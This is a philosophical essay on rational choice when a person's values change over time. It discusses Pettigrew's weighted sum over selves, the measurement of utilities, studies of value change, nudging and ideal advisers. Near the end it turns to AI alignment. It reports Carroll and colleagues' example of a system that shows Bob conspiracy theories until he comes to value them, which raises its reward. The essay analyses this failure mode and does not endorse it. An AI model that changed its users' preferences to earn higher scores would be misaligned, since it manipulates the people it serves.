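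Pettigrew recognises that his own rule can lead to similar losses, because the present self changes over time. Suppose Aneri has just begun police training and has been assigned to a future job in a control room, where she would have very little freedom. She could pay £100 to switch to a community beat, where she would have some. She now rates the beat 6 and the control room 4, but after absorbing the values of the force she will rate them 4 and 7. At each time, she gives 0.8 of the weight to her present self and 0.2 to the other one. At first, the beat scores 5.6 and the control room 4.6, so she pays to switch. Later, the control room scores 6.4 and the beat 4.4, so she pays another £100 to switch back, which leaves her with her original assignment and £200 poorer.

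Fixed equal weights would have prevented this, since the control room would have scored 5.5 and the beat 5 throughout. But Pettigrew thinks people who always gave equal weight to every self would feel alienated from their decisions. They would have to act on the concerns of selves they barely recognised, much as utilitarians may have to set aside the people and projects they care about. He adds that favouring the selves closest to one's present self is not immoral, unlike refusing to consider other people.

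His main reply is that being open to exploitation does not make a person irrational. Suppose that in the morning someone wants to see *Hamilton*, but by the afternoon they would rather see *In the Heights*. A friend with a ticket for each could sell them the *Hamilton* ticket and then charge them again to switch, although they could have had *In the Heights* for nothing. If being open to this made them irrational, nobody could rationally change their mind about anything. Besides, most people have no reason to expect such a series of offers.

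One could reply that we do criticise credences for leading to a sure loss. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40 per cent confident that Andi is under six feet, will accept a pair of bets that loses money whatever Andi's height. Pettigrew thinks these credences are at fault because some other set would do better on average over all the bets the person might face, rather than because of the sure loss itself. That comparison uses one fixed set of utilities to score the results, and people whose preferences change have no fixed set. Someone who preferred *In the Heights* all day would avoid paying twice. But if the morning's choice were final, they would miss the show that the actual person wanted that morning.

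This reply is convincing where values really change, but less so in Ahmed's example. The woman values well-being in the same way throughout, and on both Monday and Tuesday she prefers 60 units a day to 50. She has simply failed to coordinate her choices, and on Monday she would have good reason to prevent herself from trading on Tuesday. In any case, the objection hardly affects the two main choices here. Fernando's pledge is irrevocable, so nobody can sell him a way out of it, and Aneri's values will not change if she takes the conservation job.

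### Fernando and Fernanda

In the published book, the retired Fernando would rather spend the pledged tenth of his pension on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri's Fernanda has the same two sets of values in reverse order. The utilities below are illustrative.

| | Fernando now | Fernando retired | Fernanda now | Fernanda retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to charity | 8 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Keep the money for portraits | 5 | 9 | 8 | 2 |

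If the present self gets a weight of 0.8 and the retired self 0.2, Fernando should make the pledge, by 6.8 to 5.8, and Fernanda should keep the money, by the same margin. Pettigrew is happy with the result for Fernando. But Burri points out that by the same reasoning Fernanda should choose the portraits, even though the values she will have in retirement seem morally better. Burri adds that Pettigrew seems at one point to support Fernando's pledge because it is the morally better choice, which is a reason unrelated to similarity of values.

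Changing the figure of 0.2 would not solve the problem. Fernando should pledge only if his retired self gets a weight below 0.3, while Fernanda should pledge only if hers gets a weight above 0.3. Any weighting method that ignores what the values are about will treat the two alike, because their numbers are mirror images, so it can never imply that both should give to charity.

Pettigrew says that basing weights on similarity has another advantage. Suppose the retired Fernando became obsessed with portraits and rated keeping the money 99. If weights depended only on shared memories, his retired self would still get a weight of 0.2, and keeping the money would win by 23.8 to 6.8. Under Pettigrew's proposal, the retired self gets less weight as its values become more extreme, which he says ensures that Fernando will still pledge.

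It would do so only if the weight fell fast enough, in this case to below 0.03. The proposal also gives a later self less weight the more it cares about something the present self doesn't value. That seems right for portraits but wrong for someone who now despises comfort and will desperately need it at 80.

### Other grounds for the weights

Burri notes that the theory can include further considerations, such as a preference for morally superior values. If this preference raised the weight of Fernanda's retired self above 0.3, she should make the pledge. The proposal requires a standard for judging values that does not depend on what any self values, but it requires far fewer objective truths about value than a complete ranking of careers would. It might leave Aneri's weights unchanged, since neither conformity nor self-direction is obviously morally better.

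The more serious difficulty is that weighting selves by moral quality affects the result only when some self already has the better values. Suppose Fernanda has a sister who will want portraits until she dies. None of the sister's selves rates charity above portraits, so no set of weights over them will favour the pledge. Yet if the needs of other people give Fernanda a reason to pledge, they give her sister the same reason. Weighting by moral quality could also deprive retired people of a say in their own retirement because they want company and comfort while their younger selves had nobler aims. Moral reasons to give would be better considered alongside the weighted sum than built into the weights.

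One could instead give more weight to values that a person holds for longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for this in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, assuming that satisfying desires has moral value. In his example, two people each live for two hours, and someone else will paint a wall after they die. One wants the wall to be yellow throughout her life. The other wants it to be blue during his first hour of life, then changes his mind and wants it to be green during his second. If duration did not matter, satisfying any one of these three desires would be equally good, and the second person would gain influence just by changing his mind. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, a desire's weight is proportional to how long the person has it. The desire for yellow then gets a weight of 120 minutes, and the desires for blue and green get 60 each.

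His principle concerns what it would be morally good to bring about, so we can't assume it also applies to rational choice. If we used it to set weights for selves, it would help Fernanda but hurt Fernando. If each has their present values for thirty years and their later values for twenty, their retired selves get a weight of 0.4. Fernanda should then pledge, by 6.6 to 5.6, but Fernando should keep the money by the same margin.

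Weighting selves by duration would also favour long careers. Suppose Aneri has had her present values for seven years and would spend thirty-five years with an officer's values. The officer would get five sixths of the weight, and police work would score about 6.3 against 6. Pettigrew mentions a related effect, which arises because people usually choose careers when they are young. Their future selves then far outnumber their past and present ones, and can together get a large share of the weight even if each gets little. A young person could therefore make almost any set of values decisive by choosing a life that instils those values early and keeps them in place.

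Weighting preferences by how long they were held would also give full weight to values the person has abandoned. Bostrom accepts a version of this result. He imagines a sailor, Simbad, who has always wanted to be buried at sea but decides in his last week that he would rather lie in the churchyard near his family. In practice, there may be good reasons to follow his last wish, since it may be better informed or may show what he wanted all along, such as a fitting end to his life. Bostrom thinks that if no such reason applies, anyone who aims only to satisfy desires should bury him at sea. Most people choosing for themselves would probably find it odd to follow a wish they had fully given up just because they had once held it for a long time.

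A third possibility is to give a later self more weight if its values came from learning or reflection, and less if they came from pressure or habit. This fits the complaint about selling out and would count against the officer. According to Pettigrew, research suggests that police training itself makes people value conformity more, and does not just attract people whose values would have changed anyway.

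But Aneri's love of self-direction may have come from her parents or her school in much the same way. If an unreflective origin reduces a value's weight, her present values may lose as much weight as the officer's. To avoid this, we could reduce a later self's weight only when the person adopts new values because they are easier to satisfy. That would address selling out, but it would not affect Fernando or Fernanda, whose values change with age. And if we require reflection, we may have to discount generosity that Fernanda acquires just by mellowing, yet give full weight to Fernando's desire for portraits once he has thought carefully about them and decided that he deserves them.

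### What the theory can settle

Burri concludes that Pettigrew's theory offers limited practical guidance. It holds that rationality requires little more of the weights given to different selves than that they sum to 1. Pettigrew agrees that there are few absolute constraints, but he thinks some choices of weights are more reasonable than others. Burri replies that many considerations, which may interact, affect what is reasonable, so the theory can give only some useful pointers. She still recommends Pettigrew's book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

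She is right about Fernando and Fernanda. The rule lets either of them choose either option, and similarity of values does not explain why both should give to charity. But the rule can settle some cases without exact weights. If the officer would rate police work only 5, joining the police would score between 3 and 5 whatever the weights, and Aneri should choose conservation.

Even when the weights matter, a rough judgement about them may be enough. Aneri may feel sure only that a self with such different values should not count for more than her present self. The officer she would become then gets at most half the weight. Since police work is the better choice only if the officer gets more than three quarters, Aneri should choose conservation. In his draft discussion of Aneri's weights, Pettigrew supposes that conservation has a value of 6 and that police work has a value of 2 now and 18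 later. With those values, police work is better whenever the officer gets more than a quarter of the weight, so the same judgement leaves the choice open. Whether the judgement settles Aneri's choice therefore depends as much on how strongly the officer would like the work as on how much weight the officer gets.

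## Whether the values of different selves can be known and compared

A rough judgement about weights can settle Aneri's choice only if the officer's 7 and the applicant's 6 are on the same scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to calculating the Earth's average temperature from northern readings in Celsius and southern readings in Fahrenheit.

He measures a self's utilities by a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We first choose any two numbers for the outcomes the self likes least and most, say 0 for the officer's worst outcome and 10 for her best. We then look for a gamble between those two outcomes that she finds as good as police work. If the gamble offers a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, police work gets 7. If conservation is as good to her as a 20 per cent chance of the best outcome and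 an 80 per cent chance of the worst, it gets 2.

Any other pair of numbers would have described her preferences equally well, as long as the second was higher. With 0 and 20, police work would get 14 and conservation 4, and she would still make the same choices and take the same risks. The choice of numbers becomes a problem when we add the officer's utilities to the applicant's. In the table, the applicant's utilities stay at 6 for conservation and 3 for police work, and Aneri's present and later selves have equal weight.

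| Officer's worst and best outcomes | Officer's utility for conservation | Officer's utility for police work | Weighted sum for police work | Weighted sum for conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 and 20 | 4 | 14 | 8.5 | 6 |
| 3 and 13 | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 6 |

The second row doubles the numbers on the officer's scale, and the third adds 3 to them. Either change makes police work the better choice, although nothing about the officer is different. A utility scale has no natural unit or zero, so Aneri needs a way to set both.

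Fernando needs only a common unit for his two selves' utilities, because his retired self will exist whether or not he makes the pledge. Adding 10 to both of the retired self's utilities would raise the totals for the pledge and the portraits equally, so the pledge would still win. But if we doubled those utilities and kept the weights at 0.8 and 0.2, the portraits would win 7.6 to 7.2 instead of losing 6.8 to 5.8.

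### Looking for a common scale

Pettigrew thinks the strength of a desire is a real quantity that affects how disappointed people are when they don't get what they want and how much they will risk to get it. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who observed that someone who risks their life for a university education must value it very highly. But this shows only that they value it highly compared with other things they care about, not that they want it more than another person, or a later self, wants something else.

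Harsanyi proposed that we compare people by imagining being each of them. Aneri would ask whether she would rather be the officer doing police work or herself, unchanged, doing conservation work. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this well in the cases that matter most. He isn't sure he could judge whether losing his job now would be worse than seeing his child lose a job if he became a parent. Aneri might also rank the two positions by her present values without noticing, and then the officer's enthusiasm would count for too little.

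The *zero-one rule* avoids the need for empathy by giving every self's worst outcome 0 and every self's best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that people could then change how much they value everything just by using their imaginations. His character Michael keeps thinking of more horrifying tortures. Each new one becomes his worst outcome, so his utility for a lemon ice cream keeps rising. Something similar could happen to Aneri. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, and police work shows her cruelty so terrible that it would have been −30 on her earlier scale. If we reset that cruelty to 0 and keep her best outcome at 10, police work rises from 7 to 9.25. With equal weights, it would then beat conservation by about 6.1 to 6 because Aneri can imagine worse outcomes as an officer.

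Another approach is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. Jacob Ross suggested this for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Theories that disagree about how serious different rights violations are may still agree about outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated, and two such outcomes of unequal value are enough to put the theories on one scale. Aneri's taste in ice cream seems to offer similar *fixed points*, since joining the police shouldn't affect how much she likes chocolate or vanilla.

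Pettigrew shows that this doesn't work. A complete description of an outcome includes Aneri's career as well as her dessert, and the officer values every outcome with police work in it more than the applicant does. Leaving the career out of the description doesn't help, because each self then fills it in with her own expectations. Aneri can say only that the difference between chocolate and vanilla is as large for her as it used to be. This fixes the unit of her scale but not its zero, and she needs both to compare her values with her earlier self's.

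### Matching intervals

Pettigrew's own solution, which he calls *matching intervals*, is to compare a change in how much a person values one thing with the difference between how much they valued two things at one time. Suppose that Aneri, as an applicant, would have given teaching a utility of 7 and police work a utility of 3. After some years in the police, she judges that police work has risen in her estimation by exactly the amount by which she used to prefer teaching to it, so its utility for her is now 3 + 4 = 7. She also judges that conservation has fallen by the same amount, from 6 to 2. These two judgements fix the scale of her utilities as an officer, and her attitudes to gambles then give the utilities of everything else. Pettigrew thinks this solution is reasonable because Aneri only has to compare differences and doesn't have to know how intense any of her desires is in absolute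 terms.

Ahmed objects that matching intervals presuppose the comparison they are meant to supply. The example supports him. When Aneri says that the value she places on police work has risen by as much as she used to prefer teaching to it, she implies that she now values police work exactly as much as she once valued teaching. This already compares the officer's utility with the applicant's, so someone who doubted that such comparisons made sense would doubt this one too.

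The objection is decisive if Pettigrew's method has to explain what makes comparisons between selves true. It is weaker if the strength of a desire is a real quantity, as he believes, and the method is only a way of measuring it. People seem able to remember caring less about something than they do now. But only the officer remembers both sets of values, so the applicant has to guess what the officer would say.

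A rough guess may be enough. The applicant scores conservation at 6 and police work at 3, so with equal weights Aneri should join the police only if the officer would score police work above 9. The officer would have to value police work more than the applicant values conservation, and by a wider margin than the applicant's 3-point preference for conservation. Pettigrew describes police work as only very slightly the better fit, so the margin is too small. Aneri still has to compare the values of different selves to reach this conclusion, but she doesn't need an exact comparison.

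### Who needs the comparison

The weighted sum needs these comparisons, and so does the diagonal view when a person would like both lives. If we halved the officer's scale, police work would fall from 7 to 3.5, and the diagonal view would favour conservation. Bykvist answers half of the problem, because indifference to a life gives him a zero point, which a ranking alone can't provide. The zero point is enough for the marriage dilemma, but it doesn't provide the common unit needed to compare Aneri's two careers.

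Anyone who relies on present values alone avoids having to compare selves. Aneri prefers conservation by 6 to 3 on the applicant's own scale, and changing the numbers at the ends of that scale can't reverse the preference. The hindsight view also avoids the problem, since it depends on whether one later self prefers the chosen option to the rejected one. But Pettigrew's objection to that view, that he should obviously read the frothy book and not the bleak one, relies on a comparison between selves. Few people would dispute his choice of book, which suggests that at least some of these comparisons make sense.

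Some claims about weights would make sense even if the values of different selves could not be compared. In Fernando's case, doubling his retired self's scale has the same effect on the result as doubling that self's weight relative to the present self's. A weight of 0.2 therefore has no definite meaning until we fix the scale. But a weight of zero has the same effect on any scale, so we can still say that the retired Fernando deserves some weight. And if both selves preferred the pledge, it would win whatever their weights and scales.

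### Uncertainty about a later self's utilities

Even with a common scale, Aneri would have to know where her utilities as an officer would fall on it. Paul thinks that people can't know such utilities before a transformative experience, and so can't use them to decide. Paul's objection applies to theories that require rational people to choose an option because it has the highest expected utility, but not to theories that only require them to choose that option, whatever their reason. In Pettigrew's example, someone who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would still meets the weaker requirement if taking it has the highest expected utility.

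Pettigrew replies that we can treat an unknown utility like any other uncertainty. Suppose he learns that being a parent has a utility of −12 for 30 per cent of parents, 3 for 60 per cent and 10 for 10 per cent. If he has no reason to think he is unusual, he can adopt these percentages as his credences about his own utility. Becoming a parent then has an expected utility of (0.3 × −12) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.1 × 10) = −0.8, which he can compare with the utility of remaining childless.

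Paul thinks that anyone who decides by consulting other parents is alienated from their own choice, because they are relying on other people's values. Pettigrew answers that he consults other parents only to find out what he would value himself. This seems right, but in his figures he assumes that different parents' utilities are on one scale. Comparing utilities between people is harder than comparing them between one person's earlier and later selves, because a person can at least remember some of what their earlier self felt.

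Moss has a different worry, which Pettigrew discusses at length. She thinks credences can amount to knowledge, and that only those that do can justify a decision. Suppose you know that about 0.7 per cent of living people will die in the next year, and you conclude that Pettigrew's chance is 0.7 per cent. Moss says this credence isn't knowledge, because you also know that he is 35 and male, and you haven't ruled out that the risk for such people is quite different. The same problem arises when someone uses statistics about parents in general to predict how much they would value parenthood.

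Pettigrew replies that a credence based on a single statistic is usually not even justified, so we can explain what is wrong with it without requiring knowledge. The credence should also take into account the other groups a person belongs to. If he is anxious and suspects that anxious people find parenthood harder, he should adjust his credences to reflect this and his uncertainty about the size of the difference. Requiring knowledge would also be too strict. A doctor who knows that a treatment cures 98 per cent of patients can't rule out that people like her patient respond differently, but she may still have good reason to prescribe it.

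*Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (Bykvist and Stefánsson 2017) traces Paul's conclusion to her view that transformative experiences are both epistemically and personally transformative. Pettigrew's reply deals only with the epistemic effect, since Aneri can't work out from her credences how much the officer's opinion should count. *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* (Bykvist 2019) accepts "an important grain of truth" in Paul's position for a narrow range of cases, such as trying a new taste in a safe setting where no important objective values are at stake. Having a child is outside that range, and prospective parents know a good deal about what is at stake before they know how parenthood feels.

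### How much people's values change

Pettigrew cites a study of real police recruits when he introduces Aneri, but its findings don't fit her story very well. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, followed police recruits through a training course, psychology and business students through part of their degrees, and Polish migrants after their move to Britain. They first measured people's values shortly after each transition began and compared them with those of a relevant group. In all three studies, people's values already suited their new setting. Evidence that the setting itself had changed their values was clearer when more of their lives had changed. It was clearest for the migrants and less clear for the recruits, for whom the main change was to the working day.

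The first measurement came after the transition had begun, so some people may already have started to adjust, perhaps even while they were applying. Such early adjustment would look the same as choosing a setting that suited them.

If most recruits do have suitable values from the start, Aneri has less reason to expect police work to change hers. We supposed earlier that her credence in the change was 0.8. With equal weights and the officer's utility for police work at 14, joining would then score (0.8 × 8.5) + (0.2 × 3) = 7.4, above the 6 for conservation, so she should join. If her credence were only 0.3, joining would score 4.65, and she should choose conservation. With the officer's utility at 7, she should choose conservation whatever her credence, because joining scores only 5 even if she is certain to change.

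The study also gives Aneri a reason to be careful with the opinions of serving officers. Many of them probably valued conformity before they applied, so their contentment is weak evidence of how someone who values self-direction would feel. This is an example of Moss's worry about comparison groups. Bardi and colleagues also note that an officer who values self-direction might satisfy it through hobbies or a role with more freedom, such as developing new training programmes. Aneri could then do the job without her values changing as they do in Pettigrew's story.

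If Aneri's values change, they will probably change together. In four longitudinal studies, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009, *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change*) found that when one value became more important to a person, compatible values became slightly more important and conflicting ones became less important. If Aneri came to care more about conformity, she would probably care less about self-direction, so her opinion of conservation could plausibly fall as her opinion of police work rose.

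Large changes in values seem to be uncommon, however. People who care more than others about a particular value mostly continue to, even through major transitions. Any changes are usually small and often not the ones that theories predict. Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014), in *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, followed middle-aged adults for nine years and suggested that their consistent values may have helped them through difficult circumstances.

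### How well people predict the change

People may still expect too little change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 adults, most of them recruited through the website of a French television show. In their study of values, 2,717 people aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. The researchers randomly assigned some to give the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others to predict their ratings in ten years' time. They then compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, they compared what 28-year-olds predicted with what 38-year-olds remembered, since both covered the decade from 28 to 38.

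People predicted less change than the older group remembered, with a regression coefficient of −0.46 for the difference. The gap narrowed with age, but the coefficient was still −0.34 among people aged 50 and over.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves instead of data about actual change. If the older group exaggerated how much they had changed, the younger group's predictions might have been accurate. The researchers had tried to check this for personality, using 3,808 other adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The correlation between the two tests was 0.52, where a higher figure means less change. In the researchers' own sample, the correlation was 0.51 between present and remembered personality and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore remembered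 about as much change as actually occurred, but predicted too little. This is good evidence about personality, although it comes from different people and a different questionnaire. The researchers did not do a similar check for values.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg makes another criticism, reported by Berreby in Big Think. Suppose someone thinks that each of five preferences, such as their favourite food and favourite hobby, has a 40 per cent chance of changing within ten years. Their best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so they make no mistake by answering "the same" five times, even though they expect two of the five to change. A similar objection applies to the ratings of values. A person who rates conformity 4, and thinks their rating is equally likely to be 3 or 5 in ten years, may reasonably predict a 4, which the study would record as a prediction of no change.

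One of the follow-up studies avoids this difficulty. Its 1,163 adult participants simply reported how much they had changed as a person over the last ten years, or predicted how much they would change over the next ten. Again, people predicted less change than older people reported, with a coefficient of −0.74. But the question was not specifically about values, and the answers about the past again came from memory. A better test would record people's predictions about their values and then measure the same people's values years later.

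The evidence about prediction gives someone like Fernando a reason to take the possibility that he will change more seriously than he is inclined to. Aneri can't use it to predict which way her values would move, and she may even be overestimating the change when she firmly expects police work to transform her.

Questionnaires also cannot supply the common scale that the weighted sum needs. Some people report about the same well-being some time after a calamity as before it. Pettigrew mentions one possible explanation, that they now rate their lives against the far worse possibilities they have seen. If so, the same rating can stand for different amounts of value at different times, and an officer's 7 out of 10 may not represent more value than an applicant's 6.

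The researchers' last experiment shows why it matters whether a change is one of taste or of values. In a survey of 170 adults about concert tickets, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but people ten years older would pay only $80 to see their former favourite band that week. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay to indulge their present preferences. That conclusion is fair if the buyers mainly want an enjoyable evening, because they are then wrong about what they will enjoy, like someone who orders Friday's ice cream by Monday's taste. Fernando's pledge is different, because even if he underestimates how much he will want the money when he retires, correcting that mistake would not show him that he should keep the money.

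## Choosing for someone else who will change

Aneri's careers adviser won't have to do either job, but the adviser's opinion may affect which one she takes. An official who designs the application form may also affect her choice by deciding which job appears first, or which one applicants get if they leave a box blank. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call such arrangements *nudges*, which steer people towards one option without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. People often can't object to a nudge because they don't notice it, so the official needs another way to tell whether it is legitimate.

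### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off *as judged by themselves* rather than by officials. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people already have clear preferences and the nudge helps them get what they want. In the second, the nudge helps people overcome a lack of self-control. In the third, people would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or the nudge itself shapes the preferences by which they later judge it.

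Aneri's case is of this last kind. She will be glad of whichever job the form steers her into, so both nudges pass the test if we ask her afterwards. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sunstein recognises that a nudge may change a preference someone already had and leave them "happy and possibly grateful", although they would have refused it beforehand.

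In 2019, Paul and Sunstein objected that when a nudge leads to a transformative experience, the person may approve of the nudge only because the experience has changed their values. Hindsight approval has the same weakness when people choose for themselves, but here someone else benefits from it. A police force short of recruits could defend almost any recruiting trick by pointing to officers who are now content.

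Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no unique answer for such decisions. They think welfare criteria might supply one, despite serious doubts about whether the options can be compared. For Aneri, the obvious welfare criterion is Bykvist's comparison of 7 with 6, which requires a common scale for the two selves.

The official could instead use Aneri's judgement from before the nudge. Steering her into the police would then fail the test, but so would nudging Fernanda towards charity, even though she will be glad of it in retirement and most people would think it the better choice.

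*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) raises a different problem for tests that look to earlier preferences. Thaler and Sunstein judge choices by a person's own "purified" preferences, the ones that remain after correcting for flaws in deliberation. Hausman objects that people have no stable ranking of their options to purify, as behavioural economics has found. Aneri does have a clear ranking at present, but purifying the applicant's ranking and the officer's would probably give opposite results, since neither need contain a mistake.

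A stricter test would require the person's approval both before and after the change. Conservation passes this test, but police work doesn't. No nudge passes it for Fernando, who favours the pledge now and will resent it later, or for Fernanda, whose opinions change the other way. An official who followed the test would have to avoid nudging either of them, which isn't always possible, because every form has a layout and the layout can influence what people choose.

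### Pettigrew's replacement

In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2022), Pettigrew looks for a better test based on his weighted sum. Roughly, a nudge is legitimate if it steers a person towards what they would choose after giving suitable weight to the values of all their selves. Steering Aneri into the police would be legitimate only if the police officer she would become deserved more than three quarters of the weight. Later approval still counts, but producing it is no longer enough to make a nudge legitimate.

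The test can also permit a nudge that the person will later regret. Suppose Fernando's employer enrols its staff in a scheme that gives a tenth of their pensions to charity unless they opt out. If his retired self gets a low enough weight, the default is legitimate for him even if he regrets it in retirement.

However, the same default applies to every employee. If Fernanda works there too, no single weighting of retired selves' preferences makes the default right for both her and Fernando.

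So it matters who sets the weights. An employer that sets them for its staff takes over a decision that largely belongs to each person under Pettigrew's theory, and it can choose weights that justify the scheme it already wanted. Where reasonable weights would give different answers, it seems better to make people choose for themselves, with no default. This won't work for small matters, because people don't want to make dozens of active choices on one form, but such matters rarely change anyone's values.

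### The fully informed adviser

Some philosophers define a person's good by what a better-informed version of that person would want. Peter Railton gave a well-known account of this kind in 1986. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on this account clear fluids are good for him.

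Railton treats Lonnie-Plus as an adviser to Lonnie, not a model to imitate. He asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, because the two have different needs. For example, Lonnie-Plus already knows everything and has no use for an encyclopedia, but Lonnie might still need one.

Lonnie-Plus can learn about dehydration without coming to care about anything new, but Aneri-Plus can't learn about police work that way. If vivid knowledge of a career includes knowing what it is like to live it, she has to go through, at least in imagination, the years of police work that change Aneri's values.

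David Sobel (1994) considered two ways an adviser might gain such knowledge. In one, the adviser lives through each possible life in turn and remembers the earlier ones. The order may then affect the advice. Bykvist's academic could be a philosopher in Oxford or a fiddler in Sweden, and comes to prefer whichever life they lead. An adviser who tried Oxford and then Sweden might recommend the fiddle, but might recommend philosophy after trying them in the opposite order. The adviser's memories can also keep them from experiencing some lives from the inside. Sobel's example is an Amish person whose outlook depends partly on not knowing what other ways of living are like, which an adviser who remembers city life does know.

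In Aneri's case the order may make no difference, because only police work changes her values, but the result is hardly better. If Aneri-Plus tries police work second, she finishes with an officer's values. If she tries it first, she may well keep those values through her time in conservation. Either way, if she advises by the values she ends up with, she will probably recommend the police. The procedure favours whichever life changes people's values most thoroughly, so it would also favour joining a cult.

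In Sobel's other version, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, so every life starts from the same values. But at the end Aneri-Plus remembers loving police work as an officer and dreading it as an applicant, and she still has to judge between these attitudes. She would use the applicant's values if amnesia had restored them, or new values that belong to neither the applicant nor the officer if recovering the memories had changed her. Sobel also worried that such a superior adviser might see any ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

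Connie Rosati (1995) argued that appreciating a life takes particular traits and sensitivities as well as information. A third party able to appreciate every life open to Aneri would need a personality very unlike hers, and it is unclear why Aneri should care what such a person wanted for her.

A defender of ideal advisers can reply that good advisers often set their own values aside. A retired officer who loved the job might still tell Aneri not to apply, because Aneri values self-direction so much. That is a fair description of good advice, but the officer is then advising by the applicant's values, which makes the theory a version of Parfit's deliberative theory in which someone else supplies the facts. The idealisation corrects Aneri's mistakes about the two jobs, but it doesn't establish which of her selves should guide the advice.

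The table shows the implications for an *extrapolator*, someone who works out what Aneri would want under better conditions and acts on the answer.

| Whose standpoint decides | What the extrapolator has to work out | Result for Aneri |
|---|---|---|
| Her present self, better informed | What the applicant would want if she knew the facts about both jobs | Conservation, unless the facts raise police work from 3 to above 6 |
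| Her later self, looking back | Whether she would be glad of the job she took | Either job |
| The self living each life | How much she would favour each career while pursuing it | Police work, by 7 to 6 |
| All her selves, with weights | The weighted sum for each job | Police work only if the officer gets more than three quarters of the weight |
| The person she now wants to be | Which values the applicant would like to have | Conservation, if she strongly wants to go on caring about self-direction |
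| A correct set of values | Whether self-direction or conformity is really worth more | No answer unless one of them is |

More facts about Aneri would help the extrapolator fill in any of these rows, but they would not show which row to use.

### Extrapolation by machine

Designers of AI systems face the same choice if they want a system to act on what people would want and not just on what they ask for. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Parts of the proposal apply directly to people whose values change, though Yudkowsky's subject is the future of humankind and he doesn't offer it as a way to choose careers.

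Yudkowsky starts the extrapolation from the current self and lets it go a long way, but he measures its *distance* by how hard the result would be to explain to the person as they are now. A wish is close if they would accept it as soon as they heard the explanation, and very distant if they would find it incomprehensible. The system should be slow to act on very distant wishes, but more willing to let them prevent an action than prompt one. If humanity's remote descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can grasp, that is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, though it is probably a reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist.

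Yudkowsky's term *muddled* describes the self-frustrating pattern in Bykvist's marriage dilemma. A person's wishes are muddled if, for example, they would complain if they didn't get a banana but wouldn't want it if they did. Muddled wishes count for less, but he gives no rule for deciding which of the two attitudes is right. Aneri's wishes aren't muddled, because she would be satisfied with either job.

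The proposal doesn't specify what the extrapolated person experiences while growing. Yudkowsky suggests imagining that we give someone new knowledge, let them think for a year, and see what their opinion would be after fifty years of growth. Fifty years in the police and fifty years in conservation would produce two different Aneris. When extrapolations diverge like this, he wants the system to leave options open and wait for people to decide. That is sensible for a machine, but it still leaves the applicant to decide. He adds that in everyday life, a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily accept.

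He also asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, since an American of 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, including changes most people now regard as moral progress. He doesn't settle the question, and he calls his measures of distance and muddle ad hoc.

### Eight objectives for an AI system

Much of the recent technical discussion starts from a paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers usually model an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a single reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, which covers their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their evaluations. The system's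 actions can change it. If θ stands for a cognitive state, the total score over H steps is

Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), for t from 0 to H − 1

where s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t is the system's action, and R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. The designer has to say which θ should score each step, and this is the choice between selves in mathematical form.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. Bob initially scores each step of conspiracy theories at −100 and each step of being left alone at 10. After one step of conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores them at 100. If each step is counted at Bob's score at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and three steps of leaving him alone total 30, so a system that maximises the total will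 convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They themselves liken the initial-reward objective to Parfit's present-aim theory; the other matches in the table are approximate.

| Objective | Which values score each step | Closest position | Why they found it wanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Diagonal view | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores |
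| Final reward | Those held at the end | Hindsight view | Gives even freer rein to influence, since earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Present values | Can lock in poor values, or lead people into lives they will hate |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would probably have had at that step without the system | A weighted sum that leaves out selves the system creates | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still encourage harmful influence |
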